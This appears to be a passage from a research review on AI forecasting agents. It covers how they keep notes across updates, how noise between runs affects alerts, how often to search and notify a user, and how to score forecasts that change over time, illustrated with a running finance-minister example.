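Notes improved accuracy slightly, lowering the average Brier score by 0.010 compared with no memory (95% confidence interval 0.002 to 0.018). This closed roughly a quarter of the gap between no memory and the market, which averaged about 0.200 on the same forecasts. Notes were only 0.004 better than the last forecast and its reasons alone, a difference that could be due to chance.

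Notes can also preserve a mistake. On a question about the September decision of Norges Bank, Norway's central bank, all four models tested lowered their forecasts of an interest-rate rise as they kept stressing softer inflation in their notes. The market's forecast went up, and the bank raised rates. The models had instructions not to "anchor" on an earlier forecast if the evidence now pointed elsewhere.

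The researchers deliberately picked this case as the largest miss that all four models shared while the market was right. They don't show what a model without notes would have forecast, and the same articles about inflation might have misled it too. In another case, Claude Sonnet 5 mistook undated pages about a 2018 American football game for news about an upcoming one. That error was gone by the next forecast, so notes don't always preserve a misreading.

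### Missing facts cost more than misread ones

Better memory would not have been enough for these models to match the market. At the last forecast before each event, the four models scored between 0.217 and 0.244, while the market did better, at 0.176. GPT-6.1 Sol, which came out after the questions had settled, scored 0.208. These models gave one answer from a fixed set of search results, so their scores are weak evidence about the much more elaborate systems that now win forecasting contests.

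The models nearly matched the market on ordinary sports bets, which made up more than half of the forecasts. Almost all of the gap between the models and the market came from other subjects, including album sales, review scores and awards.

To find out why, the researchers had Gemini review the 111 forecasts on which the models trailed the market by more than 0.1. For each one, Gemini looked for a fact that would have improved the forecast and checked whether the models had seen it. Public information the models lacked accounted for nearly three times as much of the gap as information they had misread. Most often, another search service had returned the missing fact, or nobody had searched for it.

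Some facts were never on ordinary web pages. For one album, every search service returned projections of at most 46,000 first-week sales. The market gave a 99% chance that sales would exceed 50,000, and the album sold 61,000. Traders were presumably watching sales or streaming data.

The models did misread some news. One question was whether more than 225 ships would pass through the Panama Canal in a week. All four models read that limits on the canal allowed at most 226, so only a week at exactly the maximum would have been enough. The market probability was 6%, but three of the models gave probabilities of 43% to 60%.

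The threefold figure is approximate because Gemini had the outcomes when it assigned the causes, and hindsight makes it easier to find a fact that pointed to the outcome. However, Gemini first checked the evidence the models had read, which if anything made a verdict of misreading more likely. The result also agrees with the audit of chatbots on fresh news, in which search caused most of the errors.

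The choice of search service appeared to matter more than the choice of model, mostly because of one service, Serper. Gemini's score at the last forecast ranged from 0.212 to 0.255 depending on the service, a spread of 0.043, compared with 0.027 between the four models. The other three services were within 0.006 of each other, even though about four in five of the pages collected were each found by only one service. These results give a developer reason to avoid a poor search service, but little help in choosing between good ones.

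### Notes or the whole archive

Notes have a clearer advantage in cost. Over two weeks of news, a full replay with notes used 9.5 million tokens, the fragments of words that models read and developers pay for. Rereading everything used 19.5 million and scored about the same. The gap would widen over a longer story because the archive keeps growing while the notes stay short.

*Forecast-Dojo* (Ye, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found much the same with agents that did their own research. It tested 12 models on 230 prediction-market events, at several dates in each event's life. At each date, the model searched an archive of news up to that day, starting either from scratch or with a "belief notebook" from the previous date.

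The notebook improved Brier scores for six models and worsened them for the other six. It cut research costs for all five proprietary models, by a median of 24%. GPT-5.5's cost fell from $5.85 to $3.90 per forecast. The savings were largest when little had happened since the last forecast, which is when an agent without notes repeats the most work.

An apparent gain in accuracy can come from fewer unusable answers rather than better forecasts. With the notebook, GPT-5.6 Sol's Brier score improved from 0.554 to 0.546 (the scores run higher here because these events often had several possible answers). But the share of its answers that were unusable also fell, from 4.5% to 0.5%. On questions where it gave a usable forecast both with and without the notebook, the notebook made no real difference.

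Short notes can lose details that an assistant needs to follow a changing story. *Supersede* (2026) tested models on facts that changed during long conversations. GPT-5.4 answered 92% of the questions correctly when it could see the whole conversation, and 77% when it had only a short memory that it maintained itself. Most of the errors involved facts that the model had dropped from its memory or failed to overwrite. *Beyond the Context Window* (2026) found that a memory system that compressed conversations about 35 to 1 lost exact times and one-off details. An assistant whose notes record "her office denied it" without a time can't tell whether a report came before or after the denial.

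Retractions also test a model's notes, because the model has to find and undo whatever it took from the withdrawn report. *When Evidence Changes* (Chu, 2026) studied this with hospital records and two small models. Each stored fact was linked to its source document, so withdrawing a document also removed the facts drawn from it. None of the 288 later medication lists included a drug that only a withdrawn record had mentioned. For short records, however, using memory was less efficient than rereading. For records of about 10,000 tokens, memory became more efficient than full rereading after 2 to 14 uses, but rereading only the relevant documents was the most efficient.

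For the minister, then, a useful note would record dates, sources and what the model has already counted:

> My estimate on 12 January is 43%, up from 20%. Four other outlets copied the newspaper's rumour of 11 January, which cited unnamed colleagues, so I counted it once. Her office has not replied yet.

A model can use this note as a guide to return to 20% if the newspaper withdraws the story, and to check whether a fifth outlet has its own source if it prints the rumour.

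### Three months of replayed news

*FutureSim* (Goel, Chandak and colleagues, 2026) let agents choose when to forecast, whereas the researchers made that choice in the tests described so far. The team wrote 330 questions from Al Jazeera articles, such as who would become Nepal's next prime minister, and replayed the news from late December 2025 to 28 March 2026 one day at a time. An agent could search everything published up to the simulated date, submit or revise any forecast, keep notes in files, and move on to the next day when it chose. It also saw the answers as questions resolved.

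The questions had no answer options, so each agent had to propose possible answers and give each a probability. A perfect forecast scored 1, no forecast scored 0, and complete confidence in a wrong answer scored −1.

GPT 5.5 did best by a wide margin. By the end, its favoured answer was right on 25% of the questions, and its forecasts improved throughout. It was also overconfident. On 27% of the questions it got wrong, it had given its favoured answer a probability of at least 50%.

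Some of the other agents hardly updated their forecasts. In early runs, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Qwen3.6 Plus submitted forecasts on the first day and then skipped to the end of the simulation. The researchers had to add instructions encouraging them to revise. After that, DeepSeek updated its forecasts on nearly every question and improved a lot, while Qwen made forecasts on only 37% of the questions. GLM 5.1 made the fewest updates of the five agents. It was cautious, giving only 3.7% of its wrong answers a probability above 50%, but it scored poorly because it left weak early forecasts in place.

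In another experiment, every agent started with Qwen's first-day forecasts, which were the worst. GPT 5.5, Claude Opus 4.6 and DeepSeek all improved on them by similar amounts, but none reached zero, the score for making no forecasts, even though the simulation repeatedly showed them that their scores were negative. Goel and colleagues conclude that the agents anchored on the bad forecasts.

Neglecting to revisit forecasts may explain as much of this as anchoring does. On the 46 questions that every agent revised at least once, scores rose quickly. The researchers point out that these questions probably had the strongest news, so the comparison is not a fair test of how well the agents update. Still, the result is consistent with agents that often fail to revisit a bad forecast but can correct it when they do.

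On questions that Polymarket also covered, GPT 5.5's updates mostly went in the same direction as the market's. The model was ahead of the market on the winners of the Super Bowl and Portugal's runoff election, and well behind on a Grammy award and a British constituency election. On Nepal's prime minister, it followed the market with a lag, which the researchers attributed to the lack of social media posts in the archive. These are only a few examples, and Goel and colleagues give no average, so it's unclear whether the model or the market forecast better overall.

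Notes helped overall, and all three models that the researchers tested without memory did worse. When a search returned only weak or old articles, an agent with notes often kept its earlier estimate, while one without them reasoned from scratch and moved towards a plausible story that the evidence didn't support. Tao and colleagues measured the same steadying effect.

The same habit also caused harm. The researchers saw models treat reasons and lessons from their own notes as "hard-truths", which led to overconfident mistakes later, though they don't count how often this happened. A separate run, which supplied no new articles after the first day, gives some idea of the danger. GPT 5.5 kept revising its forecasts, mostly becoming more confident in what it already believed, and its score eventually fell below zero. A rational forecaster would have changed those probabilities only to account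 for the passage of time. The previous section described models drifting towards their existing view within one chain of reasoning, and in this run the drift continued over weeks.

One way to try to escape old forecasts is to start again now and then. When GPT 5.5 answered each question afresh on the day before it resolved, with the full archive to search, its favoured answer was right 31% of the time instead of 25%, but its probabilities scored no better. The model also handled one question at a time in the fresh runs, so the gain may have had nothing to do with escaping old forecasts.

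The researchers' improved set-up instead makes the agent write up its notes before each day ends, keeps notes on individual questions separate from general lessons, and tells the agent to change a forecast only when it finds specific new evidence. GLM and Qwen improved as the simulation went on only with this set-up. The last rule protects against random changes, but applied literally it would also keep the forecast for the minister at 20% as the deadline approached without news.

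### A belief rewritten after every search

A model's notes usually mix evidence, reasons and estimates in no fixed format. *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* describes an agent that instead fills in a form with a probability, a level of confidence (low, medium or high), the main evidence for and against, and the questions still open. The agent updates the form after every search within a single forecasting session rather than from day to day, but it faces the same problem of carrying a belief forward.

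At each step of the loop, the model reads the question, its earlier records and everything it has found so far. In one response, it writes an updated record, explains why its probability changed, and chooses what to do next, such as running a search, opening a page or submitting its forecast. The software carries out the action and adds the result to what the model reads at the next step. The session ends when the model submits its forecast, or after ten steps.

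One question was whether the reference site WorldAtlas would display the name "Gulf of America" before July 2025, after President Trump had ordered the renaming of the Gulf of Mexico. In one run, the agent started at 50% and dropped to 5% after its first search, reasoning that attempts to rename places usually fail. It then found that Trump had signed the order and that Google Maps had changed its label, and raised its estimate to 65%. By Bayes' rule, that increase implies that those facts were 35 times more likely if WorldAtlas was going to change the name than if it wasn't.

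The agent kept its estimate at 65% through seven steps of inconclusive searching. As it submitted, it reasoned that WorldAtlas used fixed map images, which take years to replace, and lowered its estimate to 28%. WorldAtlas did not make the change. The agent had already seen signs of the fixed images, so its recorded probability lagged behind its evidence for a time. Four other runs missed the issue with the images, and the average of all five was 57%.

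To measure the record's effect, the study also ran the same agent without it, but with all its earlier searches and results still visible. On questions from prediction markets, the record improved the Brier score of Gemini 3.1 Pro from about 0.045 to 0.025 and that of Gemini 3 Flash from about 0.044 to 0.028. GPT-5.4 did slightly worse with the record, but the difference could be due to chance. On questions about statistics such as share prices and temperatures, the record made little difference for any of the three models.

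These scores are low because the agent could see the market's price, and repeating that price would have scored about 0.034. Without the record, both Gemini models did worse than if they had ignored their own research and repeated the price. The record also made repeated runs agree more closely, and the typical spread between Pro's forecasts fell from 9.4 points to 3.0. The record may have helped mainly by stopping each new search result from pulling the model away from a good starting estimate. The study doesn't establish why it helped, and mentions better search queries as another possibility.

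Throwing away the older material did no detectable harm. On 100 further questions, an agent that saw only its latest record and newest search result scored slightly better than one that saw everything, though the difference could be chance. A session has at most ten steps, so this doesn't show that such a record would be enough for a story that lasts months.

The study also tried replacing the model's own judgement with Bayes' rule, using likelihood ratios derived from Gemini 3 Flash's ratings of how typical each search's results were. On 80 questions, the best version scored 0.117, compared with 0.136 for the starting estimates and 0.088 for the agent that restated its probability after each search. Even the best version had to count a likelihood ratio of 3 as about 1.5, partly because successive searches turn up overlapping evidence. Errors in ten estimated ratios can also add up to a large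 error in the final forecast.

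## How often to look and when to change the number

An assistant following the finance minister's story has to decide when to search for news, when to update its probability and when to tell the user that the probability has changed. A simple system does all three every time it searches, which is wasteful because searching is much cheaper than forecasting. Tao and colleagues paid about $130 for 14,377 search requests, less than a cent each, while Ye and colleagues paid $3.90 for each GPT-5.5 forecast, even with notes. At those prices, searching every hour for 90 days would cost about $20, and forecasting every hour would cost more than $8,000. Telling the user costs almost no money but takes up their attention.

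An assistant that only answers questions leaves most of the timing to its users. It should search whenever the story may have changed since it last searched, and it can report even small changes in its forecast, because the user wants the current figure. Its main risk is inconsistency, since two users who ask a minute apart might get 18% and 23%. It could avoid this by storing one dated forecast and reusing it until news arrives. An assistant that watches a story continuously has to make all three decisions itself, and it has many more chances to mistake its own random variation for news.

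### Why looking more often can hurt

Checking the news more often never makes an ideal Bayesian's forecasts worse on average, as long as checking takes no time or effort. Each check improves the expected Brier score by the expected squared change in the forecast, which is never negative. If the news is uninformative, the forecast doesn't change.

A language model's forecast can change even when the news hasn't. Lu and Zhang ran one small forecaster twice on the same questions, changing only the random seed. The two forecasts differed by 6 percentage points on average, and in 12% of cases they fell on opposite sides of 50%. Each forecast was the median of five answers, so single answers would probably vary more.

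If the differences are roughly normal, an average gap of 0.06 implies an average squared gap of

$$0.06^2 \times \frac{\pi}{2} \approx 0.006$$

Each new forecast therefore adds about 0.006 of movement even when there is no news. Twenty forecasts add about 0.11, compared with the 0.16 that all the real news about the minister should produce.

This noise leaves the twentieth forecast as accurate as the first. Each has a typical error of about 5 points, which worsens its Brier score by 0.003 however often the model has recomputed. The noise instead harms whoever reacts to the changes, such as a trader who pays a fee each time. Suppose an assistant sends an alert whenever a new forecast is at least 10 points away from the last figure it reported. Over twenty checks with no news, it has about a 90% chance of sending at least one false alert.

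Newer models seem steadier. In *Leakage, Recall and the Limits of Temporal Holdouts* (2026), Claude, GPT-5.5, Gemini and DeepSeek repeatedly forecast whether cancer trials would reach completion, and the typical standard deviation between runs was about 2 points for every model. Errors of that size would add only 0.016 over twenty forecasts. But DeepSeek's forecasts jumped between 0% and 100% on 21% of the trials.

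A high consistency score can also be misleading. *CFOs Meet LLMs* (2026) asked a model for each of 6,075 forecasts three times and found that 96% of the variation lay between cases. If forecasts on different questions have a standard deviation of 25 points, the other 4% of the variance amounts to a 5-point error. The score is high because forecasts differ so much from one question to another, but a 5-point error is large compared with the change a day's news would justify in a single forecast.

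### Averaging runs or starting from the old forecast

A developer can reduce this noise by averaging several runs or by giving the previous forecast some weight.

| Method | Movement in 20 updates without news | Typical error at the end | First forecast after news that justifies going from 20% to 43% |
|---|---|---|---|
| One fresh forecast each time | 0.11 | 5.3 points | 43% |
| Average of five fresh forecasts | 0.023 | 2.4 points | 43% |
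| Move a quarter of the way from the old forecast to a fresh one | 0.004 | 2.0 points | 26% |
| Ask the model to revise its old forecast, with a 2-point error each time | 0.008 | 8.9 points | 43% |

*Calculated from Lu and Zhang's 6-point gap, assuming independent errors. The 2-point error in the last row is an assumption, and that row starts from a correct forecast. The last column leaves out noise.*

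Averaging five runs cuts the chance of a false alert in twenty checks from about 90% to about 4%, but takes five times the compute. Averaging can't remove an error that all the runs share.

Moving the forecast a quarter of the way toward each new estimate takes less computation, because it treats the model's past forecasts as extra samples. The drawback is that the forecast responds slowly to real news, reaching only 36% after four updates. The fraction plays the same role as the Kalman gain, so it should be small in a quiet month and much larger once a solid report arrives.

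The last method looks the steadiest to a user because each change is small, but nothing in it corrects earlier mistakes. With a 2-point error in each revision, the accumulated error matches that of a fresh forecast after about seven revisions. Nobody has measured whether real models' errors build up at this rate. Showing a model its last forecast made its forecasts steadier in Tao and colleagues' tests, but in FutureSim, GPT 5.5 grew more confident over weeks without news. A reasonable compromise is to revise from notes most days and occasionally check the result against the average of several fresh forecasts.

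### The economics of looking and changing

Firms face a similar problem when they set prices. *Optimal price setting with observation and menu costs* (Alvarez, Lippi and Paciello, 2010) models a firm whose best price wanders at random. The firm pays one cost to find out the best price and another to change its own. It also loses money in proportion to the squared gap between its price and the best one. The Brier score penalizes forecasts in the same way, because stating $q$ when the right probability is $p$ adds exactly $(q-p)^2$ to the expected score.

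Suppose only looking is costly. Let $c$ be the cost of a look, $\tau$ the number of days between looks, $\sigma^2$ the variance that the right answer gains each day and $B$ the daily cost of a unit of squared error. The information is $\tau/2$ days old on average, so the daily cost is

$$\frac{c}{\tau} + \frac{B\sigma^2\tau}{2}, \qquad \text{which is lowest at} \qquad \tau = \sqrt{\frac{2c}{B\sigma^2}}$$

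The best policy is to check the news on a fixed schedule. If each check takes a quarter of the effort it used to, the forecaster should check twice as often. If the right probability starts moving by 6 points a day instead of 1, a forecaster who was checking every six days should check daily.

If a firm pays to change its price but not to check whether the price is right, it should check constantly and change the price when the gap between the current price and the best one passes a threshold. The threshold rises slowly with the cost of a change, only doubling when that cost rises sixteenfold. For an assistant, announcing a new estimate is usually the equivalent of paying to change a price.

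Alvarez and colleagues find that a firm facing both costs should look again sooner when the gap is close to the threshold. After finding a gap $g$ below the threshold, the firm should wait $\hat\tau - (g/\sigma)^2$, where $\hat\tau$ is the wait just after a change. Suppose $\hat\tau$ is nine days, the right probability moves by about 3 points a day and the threshold is 8 points. An assistant that finds no gap should wait the full nine days, while one that finds a 6-point gap should say nothing and look again in five.

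Surveys show that firms review their prices more often than they change them, as this model predicts. Participants in a laboratory experiment followed it less well (Khaw, Stevens and Woodford, 2017, *Discrete Adjustment to a Changing Environment*). They adjusted in jumps instead of after each new piece of information, which a threshold could explain. But they made small jumps as well as large ones, which a fixed cost of changing can't explain. Their answers were also partly random, and they preferred round numbers even when these took extra effort. A human forecaster who leaves a number alone for weeks may therefore not be following a sensible rule, and human habits are a poor guide for setting an assistant's threshold.

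The price model also assumes steady, random change, but political news comes in bursts. The model's main lesson for an assistant is to adjust the schedule to how fast the answer is changing.

Making each search more reliable can keep information as fresh as searching more often. *Information Divergence and Endogenous Evolution of Asymmetric Information* (2026) models people who have a fixed chance of getting fresh information in each period. With a 25% chance each day, their information is three days old on average. A weekly search that always finds the latest report gives the same average age as a daily search that finds it only a quarter of the time.

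### Letting events trigger a new forecast

Recomputing a forecast on a fixed schedule costs money even on days when nothing happens. Ye and colleagues found that models' Brier scores improved by 0.071 between dates with the most new evidence, but by only 0.007 between dates with the least. This supports recomputing when evidence arrives. However, they measured new evidence by what other models had written in their notes, and an assistant doesn't have that measure before it does the research.

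Counting new pages is not an adequate substitute for reading them. In Tao and colleagues' tests, the size of a model's update had a correlation of only 0.02 with the share of new web addresses in its search results, and 0.26 with the size of the market's move. An assistant could treat a sharp market move as a reason to investigate, but for most stories it needs to read the new pages and check whether any contains a new fact.

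The cumulative sum test, which statisticians use to detect sudden changes, suits a run of weak reports. The assistant keeps a running total, starting at 1, and multiplies it by each report's likelihood ratio for "her position has changed". If the total falls below 1, the assistant resets it to 1, so that months of calm can't cancel out a sudden run of bad news. When the total reaches a limit, say 20, the assistant makes a full forecast. The official notice, with a ratio of 20, would trigger a forecast by itself, as would three independent rumours with a ratio of 3 each or eight stories with a ratio of 1.5 each. A higher limit gives fewer false alarms but slower detection.

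That trade-off can be severe. *Situated Memory for Future Agent Decisions* (2026) tested it in 24 invented scenarios. When later reports came from the same source, counting each source only once cut false updates from 27.1% to 2.4%. It also cut the number of real changes detected from 22 to zero, presumably because a source that had already reported couldn't count again. With a second independent source, counting each source once still caught 22 of the 24 changes, but its Brier score worsened from 0.220 to 0.254. An assistant should ignore a reprint of the minister rumour but take into account a new report from the same newspaper that she has cleared her desk.

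Triggers also miss changes that come from the passage of time, such as the drop in the probability that an event will happen by a deadline as quiet days pass. Goel and colleagues partly addressed this by having their agents prioritize questions due to resolve the next day, then questions without forecasts, those with fresh news, and those near their deadline that the agent hadn't checked recently. Continued searching helped in their simulation, where GPT 5.5 got 25% of questions right with daily news and 18% when the news stopped after the first day.

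A new forecast may correctly keep the old number, whatever prompted it. The instructions for *AlphaBet* (2026), a forecasting agent, state that "numerical movement is not evidence of a good update", but they also prohibit copying the old forecast without assessing what the search found.

### Looking more often near a deadline

The best evidence on how the value of searching changes over time comes from *TimeSeek* (Lee, Mostafa and Shastri, 2026). It tested ten models on 150 Kalshi markets at five points in each market's life, with and without web search, without showing them the market's price. Its skill score is one minus the ratio of the model's Brier score to the market's, so zero means a tie and a positive score means the model did better.

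| Point in the market's life | Average skill with search | Models that beat the market | Average gain from search | Models that search made worse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Just after opening | −0.01 | 4 of 10 | +0.06 | 3 |
| One quarter | −0.20 | 1 | +0.20 | 1 |
| Halfway | −0.49 | 0 | +0.23 | 1 |
| Three quarters | −0.67 | 0 | +0.34 | 1 |
| Just before closing | −1.11 | 0 | +1.18 | 0 |

*Averages of the ten models' published scores.*

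Search helped most just before the close, which supports checking more often near a deadline. But the table exaggerates the pattern because the market's errors are usually small by then. A model that scores 0.04 when the market scores 0.02 has a skill of −1, although the gap is only 0.02. The models didn't necessarily become less accurate. In Ye and colleagues' tests, the average Brier score of models with search improved from 0.670 early in an event's life to 0.606 towards its end, while the market's improved from 0.597 to 0.438.

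Search helped all ten models on sports and economic data but made seven of them worse on politics, the minister's category. GPT-5.2 almost tied with the market on politics without search but fell to −0.48 with it. Each category had only 30 markets, and Lee and colleagues give no margins of error, so these results don't justify ignoring political news, but they are a reason not to assume that one more search will help.

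Some of the benefit from search may have come from leaked outcomes. The models searched for past news through a date filter, and when Tao and colleagues tested the date filters of three search services on other questions, the results still revealed 43% to 92% of the outcomes. If leaks helped the models here, a live assistant would gain less from searching.

An assistant that can see a market price should use it to decide which questions to look into. When Claude Opus 4.5 differed from the market by more than 20 points, it was right 81% of the time if the market price was near 50%, but only 20% of the time if the price was near 0% or 100%. A large disagreement with a price near either extreme is a good reason for the assistant to check whether it has missed a fact before it shares its forecast.

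### When to interrupt someone

Some changes are worth recording without alerting the user. *When Intelligence Becomes Agency* (2026) describes earlier work by Horvitz, who decided when to send an alert by weighing how critical the message is and how long it can wait against the user's attention and the cost of interrupting. *Time and Space* (2026) proposes interrupting only if a deadline is near, the matter is still open and the expected value of acting exceeds the cost of the interruption. It leaves the developer to set the value and the cost.

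The value of reporting a change in a forecast depends on what the user would do differently. An investor who plans to sell the country's bonds if the chance of a resignation passes 40% gains little from hearing that it has risen from 20% to 32%, but a lot from hearing that it has risen from 38% to 43%. An assistant that knows about the plan should use 40% as its threshold. An assistant that doesn't know the user's plans can fall back on reporting any change of at least a fixed number of percentage points.

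Most evidence about timing comes from settings other than news. *Agentic Coding Needs Proactivity, Not Just Autonomy* (2026) cites a study of 65 people in which a coding assistant that took account of the user's state had a 90% preference rate, compared with 47% for one that was always present. In another study, delaying code suggestions raised the share that programmers accepted from 5% to 19%. News alerts may work differently, since a late warning can be useless.

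### A cadence for the minister

Suppose January is quiet until the newspaper prints its rumour on the 31st, and parliament has scheduled a confidence vote for 10 March. The user has asked for alerts but hasn't mentioned any plans, so the assistant uses a 10-point threshold.

Every day in January, the assistant runs a search that uses little compute. Once a week, it lowers the forecast with the deadline formula, which adds no noise because it doesn't require a new answer from the model. The forecast falls from 20% to 14% over the month, and the assistant doesn't notify the user.

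The rumour triples the odds, taking the forecast to 32%. The assistant finds the original story, averages five fresh forecasts as a check and sends an alert that names the newspaper. It searches again after two hours, after five hours and the next morning. When the minister's office denies the rumour, the forecast drops to 19%. The assistant reports this too, and would report even a drop of less than 10 points, because the user may still be relying on the first alert. It makes no new forecast and sends no alert when it finds copies of the rumour.

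By the eve of the vote, the forecast is 20%. Suppose the minister has a 15% chance of losing and would then leave in 90% of cases. For today's forecast to equal the average of tomorrow's, the figure after a win must be about 8%. The vote's expected movement is then

$$0.15 \times (0.90-0.20)^2 + 0.85 \times (0.08-0.20)^2 \approx 0.09$$

which is more than half of the remaining uncertainty of 0.16. A quiet day in early January carried only about 0.0016. The assistant should therefore look when the result is due, not every hour of the week before, and should report the result whichever way it goes.

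| Choice | Basis |
|---|---|
| Average several runs before acting on a change | Evidence that forecasts vary between runs, plus arithmetic |
| Ignore copies | Evidence that models mistake them for confirmation |
| Make a full forecast when new facts arrive | Evidence from replayed news |
| Lower the forecast on quiet days, and look when the vote result is due | Probability theory, given assumed chances |
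| Search again two and five hours after the rumour | Weak evidence, from Twitter rumours about emergencies |
| Search daily in a quiet month | Judgement, helped by the low price of searches |
| Use a 10-point alert threshold and always report a reversal | Judgement |

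## How to score a forecaster that keeps updating

By 31 March, the assistant following the finance minister will have given several probabilities for the same event. Scoring only the last one would give the same score to an assistant that predicted her resignation in January and one that predicted it the night before.

### Averaging over the life of a question

The usual solution is a time-averaged Brier score. The scorer carries each forecast forward until the forecaster changes it, works out a Brier score for every day and takes the mean:

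$$\text{time-averaged score} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}(p_t - y)^2$$

Here $p_t$ is the forecast probability in effect on day $t$, $y$ is 1 if she leaves and 0 if she stays, and $T$ is the number of days the question is open, which is 90.

Suppose the minister leaves on the last day. A forecaster who held 20% throughout scores 0.64. One who moved to 60% after day 60 scores 0.64 for 60 days and 0.16 for 30 days, which averages 0.48.

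| Forecast | Score if she leaves on day 90 | Score if she stays |
|---|---|---|
| 20% throughout | 0.64 | 0.04 |
| 20%, then 60% after day 89 | 0.63 | 0.04 |
| 20%, then 60% after day 60 | 0.48 | 0.15 |
| 20%, then 60% after day 30 | 0.32 | 0.25 |

The last three forecasters all finished on 60%, so a score based on the final forecast would be the same for each. If she leaves, their time-averaged score worsens by about 0.005 for each day they delayed. But moving early doesn't always help, as the last column shows. Going from 20% to 60% improves the expected score only if her real chance of leaving is above 40%, the midpoint between the two forecasts.

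Metaculus averages its logarithmic scores over time in the same way, to give forecasters a reason to update. A forecast that stands for an hour counts a twenty-fourth as much as one that stands for a day.

A time average partly measures diligence. It gives a better score to an analyst who updates daily than to an equally shrewd one who updates monthly. Someone who consults a forecast on a random day should prefer the daily updater, but the score is a poor guide to which analyst weighs evidence better. Routine updates also improve the score. If the minister stays, a forecaster who reads no news but lowers the 20% every day with the deadline formula scores 0.014, compared with 0.04 for one who leaves it at 20%. Tao and colleagues kept diligence out of their comparison by making every model forecast at the same two-day intervals and averaging over those forecasts.

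Giving every day equal weight is not always the right choice. *Improving the Measurement of the Quality of Forecasts in Prediction Tournaments* argues that tournament scores usually fail to capture timing as intended. A scorer who mainly wants early warning can count January more heavily than March, provided the weights are fixed before the question opens.

### Scoring each update

A scorer can also ask how much each update improved on the forecast before it. Hanson (2007), in *Logarithmic Market Scoring Rules for Modular Combinatorial Information Aggregation*, built a kind of betting market on this idea. Anyone may change the current forecast. Once the outcome is known, each person receives the score of their own forecast minus the score of the one they replaced:

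$$\text{payment}_t = s(p_t) - s(p_{t-1})$$

When you add up these payments, the intermediate forecasts cancel out, so the total depends only on the first and last forecasts. The organiser therefore knows the maximum bill in advance, however many people take part.

The cancelling matters if one forecaster makes all the updates. These are the gains of the two forecasters from earlier, one careful and one who counted copies of the rumour as separate reports, on the quarter in which the minister stays:

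| Event | Careful forecaster | Forecaster who counted copies |
|---|---|---|
| The rumour and its copies | −0.144 (20% to 43%) | −0.928 (20% to 98%) |
| Her office's denial | +0.109 (43% to 27%) | +0.894 (98% to 27%) |
| Several quiet weeks | +0.064 (27% to 10%) | +0.064 (27% to 10%) |
| **Total** | **+0.03** | **+0.03** |

*A gain is a fall in the Brier score.*

The totals are identical because the second forecaster corrected its own overreaction. In Hanson's market, a different person might have made the correction, and whoever overreacted would have kept the loss. When scoring a single model, a scorer should look at the gain or loss from each update.

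They become more informative next to the size of the updates. Suppose a forecaster moves from $p$ to $q$ when the evidence warranted moving only a fraction $k$ of that distance. A little algebra gives

$$\frac{\text{average gain}}{\text{average squared update}} = 2k-1$$

A ratio of 1 means the updates were the right size, 0 means the forecaster should have moved half as far, and 3 means twice as far. The earlier forecaster who lowered 90% forecasts to 70%, on events that happen half the time, showed excess movement despite updating too little. That forecaster's average gain is 0.12 and the squared update is 0.04, so the ratio is 3, which correctly indicates underreaction. Random error still looks like overreaction on this measure, because a model that merely wobbles around the right answer gets a ratio of 0.

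*Belief-State Management Meets Rubric Rewards for Agentic Forecasting* (2026) tracks the Brier score at successive points in an agent's research. Forecasts generally improved from the first point to the last, but for one version of the agent they barely changed over the final quarter of the work. Scoring only the submitted forecast would not have shown how little that final quarter added.

### Comparing forecasters at the same moment

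A Brier score of 0.2 might be excellent in January but very poor on 30 March. Comparing forecasts that were in effect at the same moment removes this difference, since every forecaster faces the same question with the same time left.

The Peer score on Metaculus does this. At each instant it takes the logarithm of the probability that a forecaster gave to the actual outcome, subtracts the average of everyone else's logarithms, and multiplies by 100. Suppose one forecaster moves to 43% as soon as the rumour appears, while the rest stay at 20%. The early mover gains 76 points if the minister leaves and loses 34 if she stays, an expected gain of about 13. This advantage lasts only until the others catch up. If that takes three of the 90 days, it adds about 0.4 to the final score, so a forecaster has to be early many times to gain much.

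The fair way to compare a model without search to a prediction market is to use the market price at the model's training cutoff, because the closing price also reflects what traders learned later. *Wisdom of LLM Crowds* (2026) compared such models with the play-money market Manifold. If nobody had traded on a question by the cutoff, the study had to use the opening price, which the question's creator sets and which defaults to 50%, so beating it proves very little.

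*Kelly Betting as Bayesian Model Evaluation* (2026) compares a model that initially gives an event a 70% chance and later drops to 30% with one that stays at 30% throughout. If the event doesn't happen, the second model gets the better time-averaged score, but one question can't show whether that reflects skill or luck. Across many such questions, the first model's early forecasts were better if the event happened more than half the time.

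### Outcomes or the crowd

Scoring against outcomes is the fairest method available, because on average whoever states the right probabilities scores best. But outcomes are noisy, and small updates are the hardest to judge. If 43% is correct, a scorer would need about 390 separate questions to confirm that moving from 33% to 43% was an improvement, using the same rough test that the gain be twice its standard error. *Evaluating LLMs on Real-World Forecasting Against Expert Forecasters* (2025) cites a similar calculation for whole tournaments, in which a forecaster with some random error beats a perfect one 24% of the time over 50 questions.

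Scoring by the outcome can also penalize a sensible update. One agent in *Belief-State Management Meets Rubric Rewards for Agentic Forecasting* had to forecast whether a price would reach $188. It found a reported high of $189.33 and gave a probability of 98%, then lowered it to 45% when it noticed that only prices after the market's creation counted. If the price had later reached $188 again, this correction would have worsened the agent's score.

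A crowd forecast is available immediately and contains far less noise than an outcome. If the crowd's errors average zero and are typically 5 points, a scorer who uses it in place of outcomes needs about a hundredth as many questions, or four instead of 390. This reduction depends on the errors averaging zero. *Forecast Aggregation via Peer Prediction* (2019) states this condition explicitly for "proxy" scoring rules, which score each forecast against an estimate built from other people's forecasts. It cites earlier work that recommends averaging the forecasts and then moving the result towards 0% or 100%, because plain averages tend to be too close to 50%.

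In EvolveCast, Yuan and colleagues used the crowd's *changes* as their standard, which is harder to correct when the crowd is slow. Scorers can check for slowness by waiting to see which way the crowd moves next. Tao and colleagues ran a version of this check by simulating a bet on the model's side whenever it disagreed with the market by more than 5 points. Each bet was sold the next time data was collected, usually two days later. All four models lost money, between 11 and 14 cents per dollar staked, and three of the losses were too large to attribute to chance. Trading costs explain part of the losses, but prices also tended to move away from the models' forecasts, so these models were not ahead of a slow market.

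Rewarding agreement with a crowd also rewards copying it. *AIA Forecaster* (2025) describes an earlier language-model system that could see market prices and scored 0.109, worse than the 0.096 it would have scored by repeating the price. Without that comparison, 0.109 would look respectable. The newer system scored 0.075 on the same questions, so it was doing more than copying the price. When Tao and colleagues showed Gemini the price, its Brier score improved by 0.018 but remained 0.010 worse than the market's. Even a blend that gave the market 80% of the weight and the models 20% did slightly worse than the market alone.

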